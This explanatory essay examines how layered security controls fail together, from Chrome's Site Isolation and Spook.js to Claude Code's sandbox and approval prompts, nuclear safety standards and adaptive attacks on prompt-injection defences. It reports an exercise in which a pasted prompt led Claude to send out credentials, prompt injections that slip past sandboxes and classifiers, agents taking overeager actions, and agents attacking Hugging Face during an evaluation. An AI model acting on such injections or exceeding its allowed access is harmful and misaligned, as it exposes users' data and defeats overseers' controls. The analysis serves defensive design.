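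Chrome combines related pages into one process when memory runs short, which happened on a test computer with 16 GB once 33 sites were open. An attacker can also have the hostile page open the target page, and in the researchers' tests this always put both in the same process. On the blogging service Tumblr, blogs shared a domain with the login page, so a malicious blog could steal a visitor's Tumblr password.

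The researchers also turned their code into a browser extension that asked for no permissions. Chrome sometimes ran several extensions in one process, which let the malicious one read the master password for LastPass, a password manager. That password unlocks every other password in the account. Google responded by separating extensions from one another. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, said in The Record's *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature* that he would not call the attack a break of Site Isolation, since properly isolated sites remained out of reach. He objected to Chrome's assumption that all pages on a domain trust one another.

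It is hard to tell whether the older protections would have prevented the attack. It measured time with a counter in SharedArrayBuffer, a feature Google had brought back because of Site Isolation, which Agarwal and colleagues note is somewhat ironic. Without SharedArrayBuffer, they would have needed another way to measure time, but a demonstration by Google's security team suggests that they could have found one. In that demonstration, Röttger and Janc (2021) built several Spectre attacks in JavaScript, including versions that work with coarse clocks.

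| Version of Google's demonstration | Speed | Time to read 10,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Clock with steps of 5 microseconds | 8,000 bytes per second | about 1 second |
| Published version, which works without SharedArrayBuffer | 1,000 bytes per second | 10 seconds |
| Clock with steps of 1 millisecond or worse | 60 bytes per second | nearly 3 minutes |

Even the slowest version could read a password in about a second once it had found the right place in memory. Finding that place would take far longer than with a precise clock, and the user might close the tab first. The comparison with Spook.js is also inexact. Google's published attack only had to remove data from the processor's smallest cache, while Spook.js also had to clear it from the largest, which is harder and less reliable. The coarse clocks would probably have slowed Spook.js or forced its developers to redesign it, but there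 is little reason to think they would have made such an attack impossible.

The compiler protections might have done more against Spook.js, which gets the processor to mistake a specially built object for a list and read from an address the attacker has written into the object. V8's advice describes a protection that restricts which position in a list the code can reach after a wrong guess. It would not have helped, because Spook.js reads the first position and falsifies the location of the list itself. The V8 team's later account describes a stronger method, zeroing every value read after a wrong guess, which should have blocked this form of the attack. That is an inference from the two designs, since Agarwal and colleagues attacked Chrome with its default settings. An attacker could also have got around the stronger method by using variant 4, which V8's team had not managed to block.

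No criminal is known to have exploited the trade. V8's team knew of no Spectre attacks outside research when it described its work. The *Spook.js* researchers say on their website that they have no evidence either way about abuse of their attack, and that it would be unlikely to leave traces in ordinary system logs. Researchers have demonstrated the exposure on real websites, but whether it has harmed actual users is unknown.

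### Restoring a control and postponing its removal

Google restricted SharedArrayBuffer again in Chrome 92, but not in response to Spook.js. Vahl (2020) proposed the change in *Intent to Ship* in November 2020, the year before researchers published the Spook.js attack. Since Chrome 92, a page can use SharedArrayBuffer only under a stricter quarantine called cross-origin isolation, which blocks other sites' content unless those sites explicitly allow it. According to web.dev's *A guide to enable cross-origin isolation*, more precise timers also require this isolation.

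The reason was a weakness that Google had recognised when it brought the feature back. Google's *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92* explains that Site Isolation relied on a filter to keep other sites' private files out of a page's process. The filter blocked a file only if its format didn't match how the page had requested it. If a page requested an image and the other site returned account data, the filter discarded the data, but it let through any real image, even a private one. Cross-origin isolation closes this gap by requiring the other site's consent.

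Google took longer to restore the control than to relax it. SharedArrayBuffer came back within weeks of the Site Isolation announcement, but by the time Google restricted it again, websites depended on it and the change could break working products. Google offered them a temporary exemption until Chrome 113, then extended it to Chrome 124 (*The deprecation trial for SharedArrayBuffer on desktop Chrome is extended*).

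Mozilla has been slower to give up Firefox's old protections. *Disable Spectre Mitigations for Desktop*, an entry by Ritter in Mozilla's public bug tracker, proposes turning off Firefox's compiler protections on desktop computers once the browser's own version of site isolation is ready. The entry lists other work that has to come first, mostly on data that hostile code could still reach inside a page's process. Mozilla has since released its site isolation, but the entry is still open after about five years because parts of the list are unfinished. One contributor suggested disabling the protections for a while before deleting them, and pointed out that other programs use Firefox's JavaScript engine without equivalent isolation.

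Mozilla's caution did not make Firefox immune. Agarwal and colleagues mention a separate attack by Ragab and colleagues that could read arbitrary memory addresses in Firefox with all its protections switched on. That attack exploited a different processor behaviour, which fits the V8 team's argument that such protections are always incomplete. Faced with the same decision, Google relaxed the controls when the quarantine arrived and dealt with the gaps afterwards, while Mozilla listed the gaps and is still waiting for them to be closed.

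### Claude Code's approval prompts

Neglect had already weakened user approval as a control in Claude Code before Anthropic deliberately relaxed it further. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. The design depended on users, mostly software developers, being able to judge the commands they were shown.

Users approved about 93% of the requests. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it. Its claim that attention declined is plausible, and it has the best access to the data, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

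Developers were already neglecting permission prompts before Anthropic introduced the quarantine, and this was one of the reasons for introducing it. Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent write only inside the project folder and blocked network access by default. Inside those limits the agent could mostly work without asking for permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

Anthropic argues as a general principle that a tight perimeter allows people to relax their oversight. It also publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code, a closed-off environment designed to let the agent run unattended. It reasons that an approval works only if the person is alert and understands the command, while a sandbox enforces its limits regardless. An internal exercise in February 2026 supports this. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included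 an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

But a perimeter only limits damage outside it. An agent in Claude Code's sandbox can still ruin the project it is working on, and data can leave through a permitted route, as it did in the Cowork case through Anthropic's own domain. The sandbox also depends on the approvals it was meant to replace. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply its limits to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without them. Approval fatigue can therefore defeat both controls. People may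 read approval prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Anthropic gives no figures on this.

Experienced users were already approving actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. This may be a sensible use of attention, since a person who watches the whole task can notice a problem that no single command reveals. Anthropic expects this supervision to become less effective as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

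Anthropic has also handed some of the remaining approvals to software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier based on a language model decides whether a command may run. It lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Without comparable figures for human reviewers, nobody can tell whether the replacement was an improvement.

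Anthropic describes the role of auto mode in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The main text presents the classifier as a way to compensate when no sandbox is available, but a footnote describes it as one layer inside a sandbox and not a substitute for one. The footnote's reading is safer, because the 17% that gets past the classifier matters much more on a computer with no other safeguards.

None of the incidents Anthropic describes resulted from the drop in prompts or from auto mode. Developers also reduce safeguards for testing. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that the company ran with reduced safeguards.

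### Endpoint security and Claude Cowork

Many companies install endpoint detection software on their employees' computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections, and alerts the security team when something looks like an attack. It cannot inspect what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appears only as one large process.

The isolation that kept Claude away from the rest of the computer also prevented endpoint monitoring software from observing Claude, so these companies went without that monitoring although nobody had decided they should. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed. It came up when corporate security teams evaluated the product and asked why their tools could not see inside the isolated environment.

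Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators retrieve event records afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic also notes that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request, so even a complete log may not reveal a theft. Endpoint software might miss such a request too, but it can at least compare it with everything else happening on the computer at that moment.

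Anthropic later loosened the quarantine, partly because of the same opacity. Cowork originally ran connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software, inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the local ones out, partly because they were harder to audit inside and partly because some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. Anthropic also moved out the main program that directs Claude's work, because a failure of the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. Anthropic judges that this second change had little effect on security, since the code Claude writes still runs inside. Both changes had good reasons, but a company that approved Cowork based on its original design would need to review that decision.

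Anthropic reports no attack that succeeded because endpoint software was excluded. This is weak reassurance, since that software would have helped detect such an attack.

Quarantines for text can have a similar effect. In the invoice example, the acting model receives an account number and an amount but not the email they came from, so it cannot detect a change in the supplier's writing style or unusual urgency in the message. Before the quarantine, it might sometimes have detected these signs, though no designer would rely on it to do so.

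### Why adding a safeguard can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan described a more general form of the problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure and identified three ways redundancy can backfire.

An added safeguard can itself cause a failure that defeats the others. Each new guard, for example, might help a thief from the inside. A quarantine carries a similar risk because it adds new code, including whatever a team writes for the handoff. Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they assume that someone else will catch a problem. An employee who approves invoices may check them less carefully after hearing that the system now has a quarantine, even though the quarantine's designers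 may have counted on that employee to catch false account numbers.

The third mechanism, overcompensation, comes closest to the cases here. People who believe a system has become safer use it in riskier ways, which cancels some or all of the benefit. In a possible example, Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. It attributes the change to the growing value of capable agents as well as to better safeguards, so overcompensation is at most part of the explanation. A team may reasonably give up some of its new safety to do more useful work, provided it knows how much it has gained and how much it is giving up.

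Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Chrome's history is a partial counterexample. Google gave up some protection against Spectre, but Site Isolation blocked attacks between unrelated sites that the old protections had only made harder. Most users were probably safer afterwards, even though pages on a shared domain lost some protection. How much protection a team loses by removing a control depends on how the remaining controls fail.

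Researchers have studied overcompensation most closely in road safety, where they usually call it risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) concluded that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths overall. He found fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians, consistent with his theory that protected drivers may take more risks. In a study of Munich taxis by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as less careful.

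Other studies have found little or no compensation. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that they made drivers careless. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet, and 18 of them did not support the idea. People do not cancel out every safety measure by taking more risks, so we should not assume that a quarantine always makes a team careless.

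*Risky Business* (Hedlund, 2000) offers a way to reconcile these results. It suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they know about it, when it affects them directly, when they have something to gain by changing their behaviour and when they are free to do so. A sandbox for a coding agent seems to meet all four conditions. Developers know it is there, it changes how they work, fewer interruptions save them time, and they can often change the approval settings themselves. It is therefore reasonable to watch for compensation, but the comparison with drivers and cyclists is only an analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it on teams that run AI agents.

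## What it takes for layers to fail independently

How much protection a company loses by dropping the invoice assistant's filter and approvals depends on how often those controls would have stopped an attack that got past the quarantine. Multiplying the controls' separate miss rates gives the correct answer only if the controls fail independently.

### The product rule

A control's miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to stop. Take three of the invoice assistant's controls, and consider only malicious invoices whose hidden text tries to pass an instruction to the acting model. Suppose the filter misses 10% of these attacks, the quarantined reader misses 1%, and the employee who approves payments misses 50%. The figures are only illustrative. If the controls fail independently, the share of attacks that beats all three is the product:

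0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 attack in 2,000.

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The product of the layers' failure rates is therefore right only if the employee misses half of the attacks that have already beaten the filter and the reader, the same share as for attacks in general.

| Controls in use | Attacks that succeed while the quarantine works | Attacks that succeed after a slip opens it completely |
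|---|---|---|
| Filter, quarantine and approval | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Quarantine alone | 1 in 100 | all |

While the quarantine works, dropping the filter and the approval lets through 20 times as many attacks, although a team might still accept the resulting 1% miss rate. If a slip such as the notes field opens the quarantine completely, the filter and the approval still hold the miss rate to 5%, but without them every attack succeeds.

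Even a brief lapse in the quarantine has a large effect on the average miss rate. Suppose the quarantine is open for 1% of the year, or three to four days, and attacks arrive evenly. The miss rate for the whole year is then about 1 in 1,000 with all three controls and about 1 in 50 with the quarantine alone. In both cases, half of the year's successful attacks happen during those few days.

### What a control adds to the others

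Whether or not three controls fail independently, their combined miss rate is the first control's miss rate, times the second's miss rate on attacks that beat the first, times the third's miss rate on attacks that beat both. The second and third figures are conditional miss rates, measured only on attacks that have already beaten the earlier controls.

Suppose the filter and the quarantined reader both depend on similar language models, so that wording which deceives one often deceives the other. The filter still misses 10% of all attacks, but it misses 80% of those that beat the reader. The employee still misses half. The share that beats all three controls is then

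0.01 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.004, or 1 attack in 250.

That is eight times the figure from the product rule. Without the filter, the share would be 1 in 200, so the filter stops only one in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An ordinary test of the filter would not reveal this, because the filter would miss 1,000 of 10,000 test attacks and only 80 of those would also beat the reader.

A control's value as a layer depends on its conditional miss rate, which is the share of attacks it misses among those that beat the other controls. If that rate is 100%, the control adds nothing, however well it does alone. But a simple rule that holds any payment to a recently added account could be a useful layer even if it stops only 10% of all attacks, because most of them don't ask for a payment to a new account. If it stops 80% of the attacks that beat the other controls, it cuts successful attacks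 to a fifth.

A layer's conditional miss rate also changes when a team removes another layer. If a company runs two copies of the same filter, each has a conditional miss rate of 100% while the other is running, so the company can remove either one without losing protection. But if it removes both because each looked worthless, it loses all the protection the filter gave.

To measure a conditional miss rate, a team has to run every control on every test attack, including attacks that another control stopped. It also needs many attacks. In the example, only about 50 of 10,000 test attacks would get past both the reader and the employee, and the team can measure what the filter adds only on those 50.

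### The beta-factor model

Engineers who cannot measure every combination of failures often estimate a single number, beta (β), the fraction of a control's failures that it shares with the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this method, the beta-factor model, in a handbook for its risk analysts. If each component fails with probability Q, the model divides Q into a separate part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. It assumes that a shared failure takes out every component in the group at once.

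Take three controls that each miss 5% of attacks, and suppose they share a tenth of their failures. All three miss an attack if they have a shared failure or if each happens to fail separately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³ = 0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.5%.

The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%. If the controls share a tenth of their failures, the joint miss rate is about 40 times higher.

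Almost all of the joint miss rate comes from the shared part. A fourth control of the same kind would lower the rate only from 0.509% to 0.500%, and adding more could never bring it below 0.5%. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would roughly halve the joint miss rate. Under these assumptions, making the existing controls more different helps far more than adding another similar one.

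The model is deliberately crude, since it ignores failures that affect two controls but spare the third. The NRC says that plant operators have mostly replaced it with finer models, although it remains useful when data are scarce. The NRC's own plant models use a set of alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For three components, any one of which is enough to do the job, the probability that all fail is

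(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

Suppose again that each control misses 5% of attacks and shares a tenth of its failures, but that α₂ is 0.07 and α₃ is 0.03. The joint miss rate falls to about 0.18%, which is still around 15 times the rate if the controls failed independently. The two models' results differ by a factor of nearly three, so the joint miss rate depends heavily on how shared failures spread among the controls.

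The NRC estimates its factors from years of failure records from working plants. A team that builds an AI assistant usually has no such records, so its value for β is a guess. The team can still try several values to see how quickly the promised protection disappears.

### Why separate teams produce the same failures

Some shared failures have an obvious cause, such as two controls running on one server. But controls can fail together even if different teams build them without any contact. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved this in 1985 for software that engineers build in several versions, hoping one will work where another fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the proof for non-specialists.

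The proof starts from the idea that some cases are harder than others. For each possible case x, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built version fails on it. Applied to security, a version is a control, a case is an attack, and a failure is a miss. If two teams work independently, then for any particular attack x,

P(both miss x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

The product rule holds here because x is fixed. But a defender does not know which attack will come next, so the useful figure is the average of θ(x)² over all the attacks that might arrive. Variance, the standard measure of how much a quantity varies, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

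P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally hard. Attacks nearly always differ in difficulty, so the product rule gives too low a figure.

For example, suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and each control misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and each control misses 19%. Each control then misses 10% overall. The product rule predicts that two such controls miss 1% together. The correct figure is

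(0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 = 0.0181, or 1.81%.

The extra 0.81 percentage points are the variance, and they arise because a miss by the first control is evidence that the attack is hard. After such a miss, there is a 95% chance that the attack comes from the hard half, so the second control's chance of missing rises from 10% to 18.1%. In the invoice example, hidden text that reads like an ordinary payment reminder is probably hard for a filter, a language model and a tired employee to catch.

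The effect is larger when most cases are easy and failures cluster in a few. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five possible cases, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.0034% of the time. The true figure is 0.37%, more than 100 times higher, so adding a second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

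### Controls with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams work in the same way and so find the same cases hard. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for one and θ_B for the other, and the result becomes

P(both miss) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

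Covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both controls to catch, and negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the joint miss rate is lower than the product rule predicts. Suppose the second control in the previous example misses 19% of the attacks that are easy for the first, and 1% of those that are hard for the first.

| Attacks | First control misses | Both miss, same difficulties | Both miss, reversed difficulties |
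|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| Second half | 19% | 3.61% | 0.19% |
| All | 10% | 1.81% | 0.19% |

Each control in the table misses 10% of attacks overall, but the pair with reversed difficulties lets through less than a ninth as many attacks as the similar pair. A team comparing only overall miss rates could not tell the two pairs apart.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that designers can count on negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller did find it in data from one experiment, but the case was artificial because researchers had planted the errors. In ordinary projects, the difficulties probably differ somewhat without being opposite, so the joint miss rate should fall between the product of the individual miss rates and Eckhardt and Lee's figure.

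A new control that fails on different cases can also help less than a second control like the first if it is weak. Suppose the first control misses 1% and 19% of the two halves as before, and the new one misses 60% of the first half and 30% of the second. The new control is weaker on the half where the first is stronger, but the pair still misses (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.30) / 2, or 3.15%. With a second control like the first, the pair would miss only 1.81%.

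### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Some engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Its supporters expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that programmers would make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, and they tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

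Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system that takes radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same common faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

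Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated that 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance could not explain it.

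About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first failed too. The shared faults found in an early analysis all involved programs from both universities, so distance and different teachers had not prevented them.

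Knight and Leveson later reported that voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, a factor of about 17. But the programs' individual failure rates imply that if they had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been far lower, about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement is weak evidence about any particular system.

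### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed no proper development standard, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own project, in which six teams working in six programming languages had produced 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair.

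Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. The reliability of voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and in their data, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the Los Angeles project had measured joint failures. They also noted that their students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, although they accepted that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the tests may have been harder.

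Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs using methods close to those the critics recommended. A group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data and again found that the programs did not fail independently. The project's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, contrasts software with hardware, where failures from physical wear can be independent, so duplicating parts can bring large gains.

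Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on whether failures are independent. They claimed only that the independence assumption failed for one problem, and a second experiment supported this. The critics may be right that a better process would reduce joint failures, but they offered no controlled comparison to show it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 146 pairs in different programming languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same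 cases.

The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues trace other shared failures to an ambiguity in the specification. If everyone works from the same unclear instructions, changing the programmer, the model or the language does little to prevent such failures.

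Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. It removed individual mistakes much more effectively than shared ones. Over two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, and none more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of the remaining failures came from a single shared block.

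These experiments concern programs that vote, while the controls in an AI assistant usually work in series, and any one of them can stop an attack. The experiments also use ordinary random inputs. The results are good evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, but their ratios can't be used to estimate how often a particular filter and a particular approval step will fail together.

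### Attackers who choose the case

All of these models average over the cases a system is likely to meet. Littlewood and colleagues call the probabilities of these cases the demand profile. In a nuclear plant, the demand profile depends on physical events such as pump failures, which occur regardless of where the safety software is weak. But an attacker can study the controls and choose the input most likely to beat them.

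Against such an attacker, the joint miss rate on the worst case matters more than the average, which may be much lower. In the example with two similar controls, the average joint miss rate is 1.81%, but an attacker who recognises the hard half and uses only those attacks succeeds 3.61% of the time. If the attacks that are hard for one control are easy for the other, the joint miss rate is 0.19% in both halves, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Controls with different weaknesses therefore lower the average joint miss rate and leave no obvious place to attack.

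Rare weaknesses matter most. Suppose two controls always miss invoices in one unusual layout, which only one attack in a million uses. This barely affects the average failure rate, so a test with 10,000 typical attacks would probably miss it. But an attacker who discovers the layout can use it in every attack and succeed each time. A slip also does little harm until someone finds it.

Software faults are especially easy for an attacker to reuse. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on a particular input will generally keep failing on it until someone fixes the fault. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so an attack on one may need a few tries, but repeating it takes little effort.

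A low miss rate also gives less protection against an attacker who simply keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 2,000, someone who sends 1,000 malicious invoices has a 39% chance of getting at least one through. If p is 1 in 100, sending 100 invoices gives a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

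How much an attacker can learn depends partly on what the system reveals. An attack might have to get three details right, one for each control, with only one of 100 possible values working for each. If the attacker sees only whether the whole attack succeeded, finding the right combination may take up to a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100). If error messages reveal which controls rejected each attempt, the attacker can find the details one at a time in at most 300 attempts (100 + 100 + 100), even though the controls are the same.

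Testing cannot fully remove this uncertainty. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must pass about 4,600 test cases without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. By the same method, the invoice company would need to run about 9,200 test attacks with no successes to support its figure of 1 in 2,000. The figure would still apply only if future attacks resembled the test attacks, and attackers have good reason to make them different.

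Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the level of reliability aircraft software needs, no practical experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent. They also reject treating independence as self-evident, because the informal arguments for it are too weak.

### What safety engineers count as independent

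Nuclear and chemical engineers also cannot wait for enough accidents to measure how safeguards fail together, so their standards set conditions that a safeguard must meet before it counts as a separate layer.

According to the Safety Reports Series of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), when engineers apply defence in depth properly, a failure at one level does not spread and weaken the next. The invoice assistant would fail this test if its approval screen displayed a supplier name and a reason for payment written by the quarantined reader. An attack that compromises the reader would then also control what the employee sees, weakening the approval step when the company most needs it.

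The IAEA's design rules for reactors, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, require the levels of defence to be independent as far as is practicable. They also require designers to consider common causes of failure when deciding how to use redundancy (spare equipment), diversity (different kinds of equipment) and physical separation. Spare equipment helps with random breakdowns, but without diversity and separation, a shared fault or disaster could disable all of it.

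The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 shows what happens when layers do not fail independently. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was prepared for flooded the site and left twelve of its thirteen emergency generators unusable. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

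If each of those twelve generators had an independent 1% chance of failing, the product rule would put the chance of losing all of them at 1 in 10²⁴. The failures were not independent, because one flood reached nearly everything. Some of the generators used air cooling instead of seawater and stayed dry in a different building. Despite these differences in design and location, two of them were useless because the flood had reached the electrical equipment that distributed their power. One air-cooled generator and its connections survived, and it kept two other reactors at the site cool.

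The NRC looks for dependencies between components by grouping those that might fail for the same reason. Analysts consider whether components share working conditions, surroundings, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance. The NRC normally puts emergency generators from different manufacturers in one group because their surroundings and maintenance are similar. It also notes that components from different manufacturers do not always differ in design.

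Safeguards with different designs can also share a part that makes them all fail. Designers use both electric motors and steam turbines to drive pumps so that the loss of one power source cannot stop all the pumps. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, pumps of both kinds failed because they had the same sort of packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft. The NRC doesn't recommend modelling every shared part of this kind, because it has too little data to do so reliably. It tells analysts to treat the possibility of such failures as an uncertainty.

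Chemical plants and refineries follow a more numerical approach under an international standard called IEC 61511. Engineers list the independent protection layers that could stop a particular accident and give each one credit for reducing the risk. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the engineer Ed Marszal explains that the standard limits how much credit they can give the ordinary control system that runs the plant. They may credit it with reducing risk by a factor of no more than 10 and count it no more than twice in one accident scenario, and they must show that the functions they count are independent. The standard also calls for a separate assessment of common causes of failure.

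A factor of 10 means that an analyst may not claim a miss rate below 10% for the ordinary control system, however well it has performed. This limits how far the analyst can multiply optimistic numbers. Marszal also warns against treating a hot standby, a spare controller ready to take over, as redundancy. A spare that runs the same program can replace a broken controller, but it repeats any mistake in the program.

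Independence is only one of seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, proposes for an independent protection layer, according to the safety consultancy Primatech. The others are functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. To meet the functionality condition, a layer must work in real operating conditions and in time to stop the accident, even if other layers have failed. An activity log that someone reads the next morning might help a company recover a stolen payment, but it would not qualify as a layer that prevents the theft.

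The last three attributes concern what happens after installation. Someone must be able to check that the safeguard still works, unauthorised people must not be able to alter it, and the plant must review changes that could affect it. Under a similar rule, adding the notes field would have required a review of whether the quarantine's 1% miss rate still held and whether the company needed to restore the filter and approvals it had dropped.

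## Evidence on whether AI safeguards fail together

A nuclear engineer can check whether two pumps share a power supply or a maintenance crew. The equivalent check for an AI assistant is to identify what each control relies on to stop an attack. Many controls rely on a language model, or a smaller model of a similar type, to recognise malicious text. Others use ordinary code to limit what the assistant can do, regardless of the text it reads. The controls that judge text are the obvious candidates for failing together.

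### Defences that depend on recognising bad text

Developers of prompt-injection defences have usually tested them on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, adjusting each attack to the defence it faced. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

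| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds wording that marks, repeats or reinforces the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detection (4) | Uses a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | Runs a secret test that an injection should disturb | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

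Two of the twelve defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, and the other ten defend against prompt injection. All twelve need a model to draw the right conclusion from text an attacker wrote. Many of the successful attacks were not obviously harmful, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate messages. The detectors already blocked too much. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

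This is good evidence that the defences share a weakness, but it does not measure how often they fail together, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one separately and chose an attack to suit it. An attacker may be able to beat each of two filters with a different text but have no single text that beats both.

The miss rates are also too high to show much about dependence. If two controls each miss 95% of a set of attacks, each stops only 5%, so together they stop at most 10% and both miss at least 90%. They cannot both miss more than 95%, so the joint miss rate lies between 90% and 95% whether or not the controls fail for the same reasons.

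Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks kept working when several guardrails ran together, but their tables only give rates for one added defence at a time. One of the twelve defences, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with extra training against injections. The researchers paired other defences with both this model and the ordinary one, so some of the results still show how two controls perform together. An automated search made as many as 800 attempts on each scenario.

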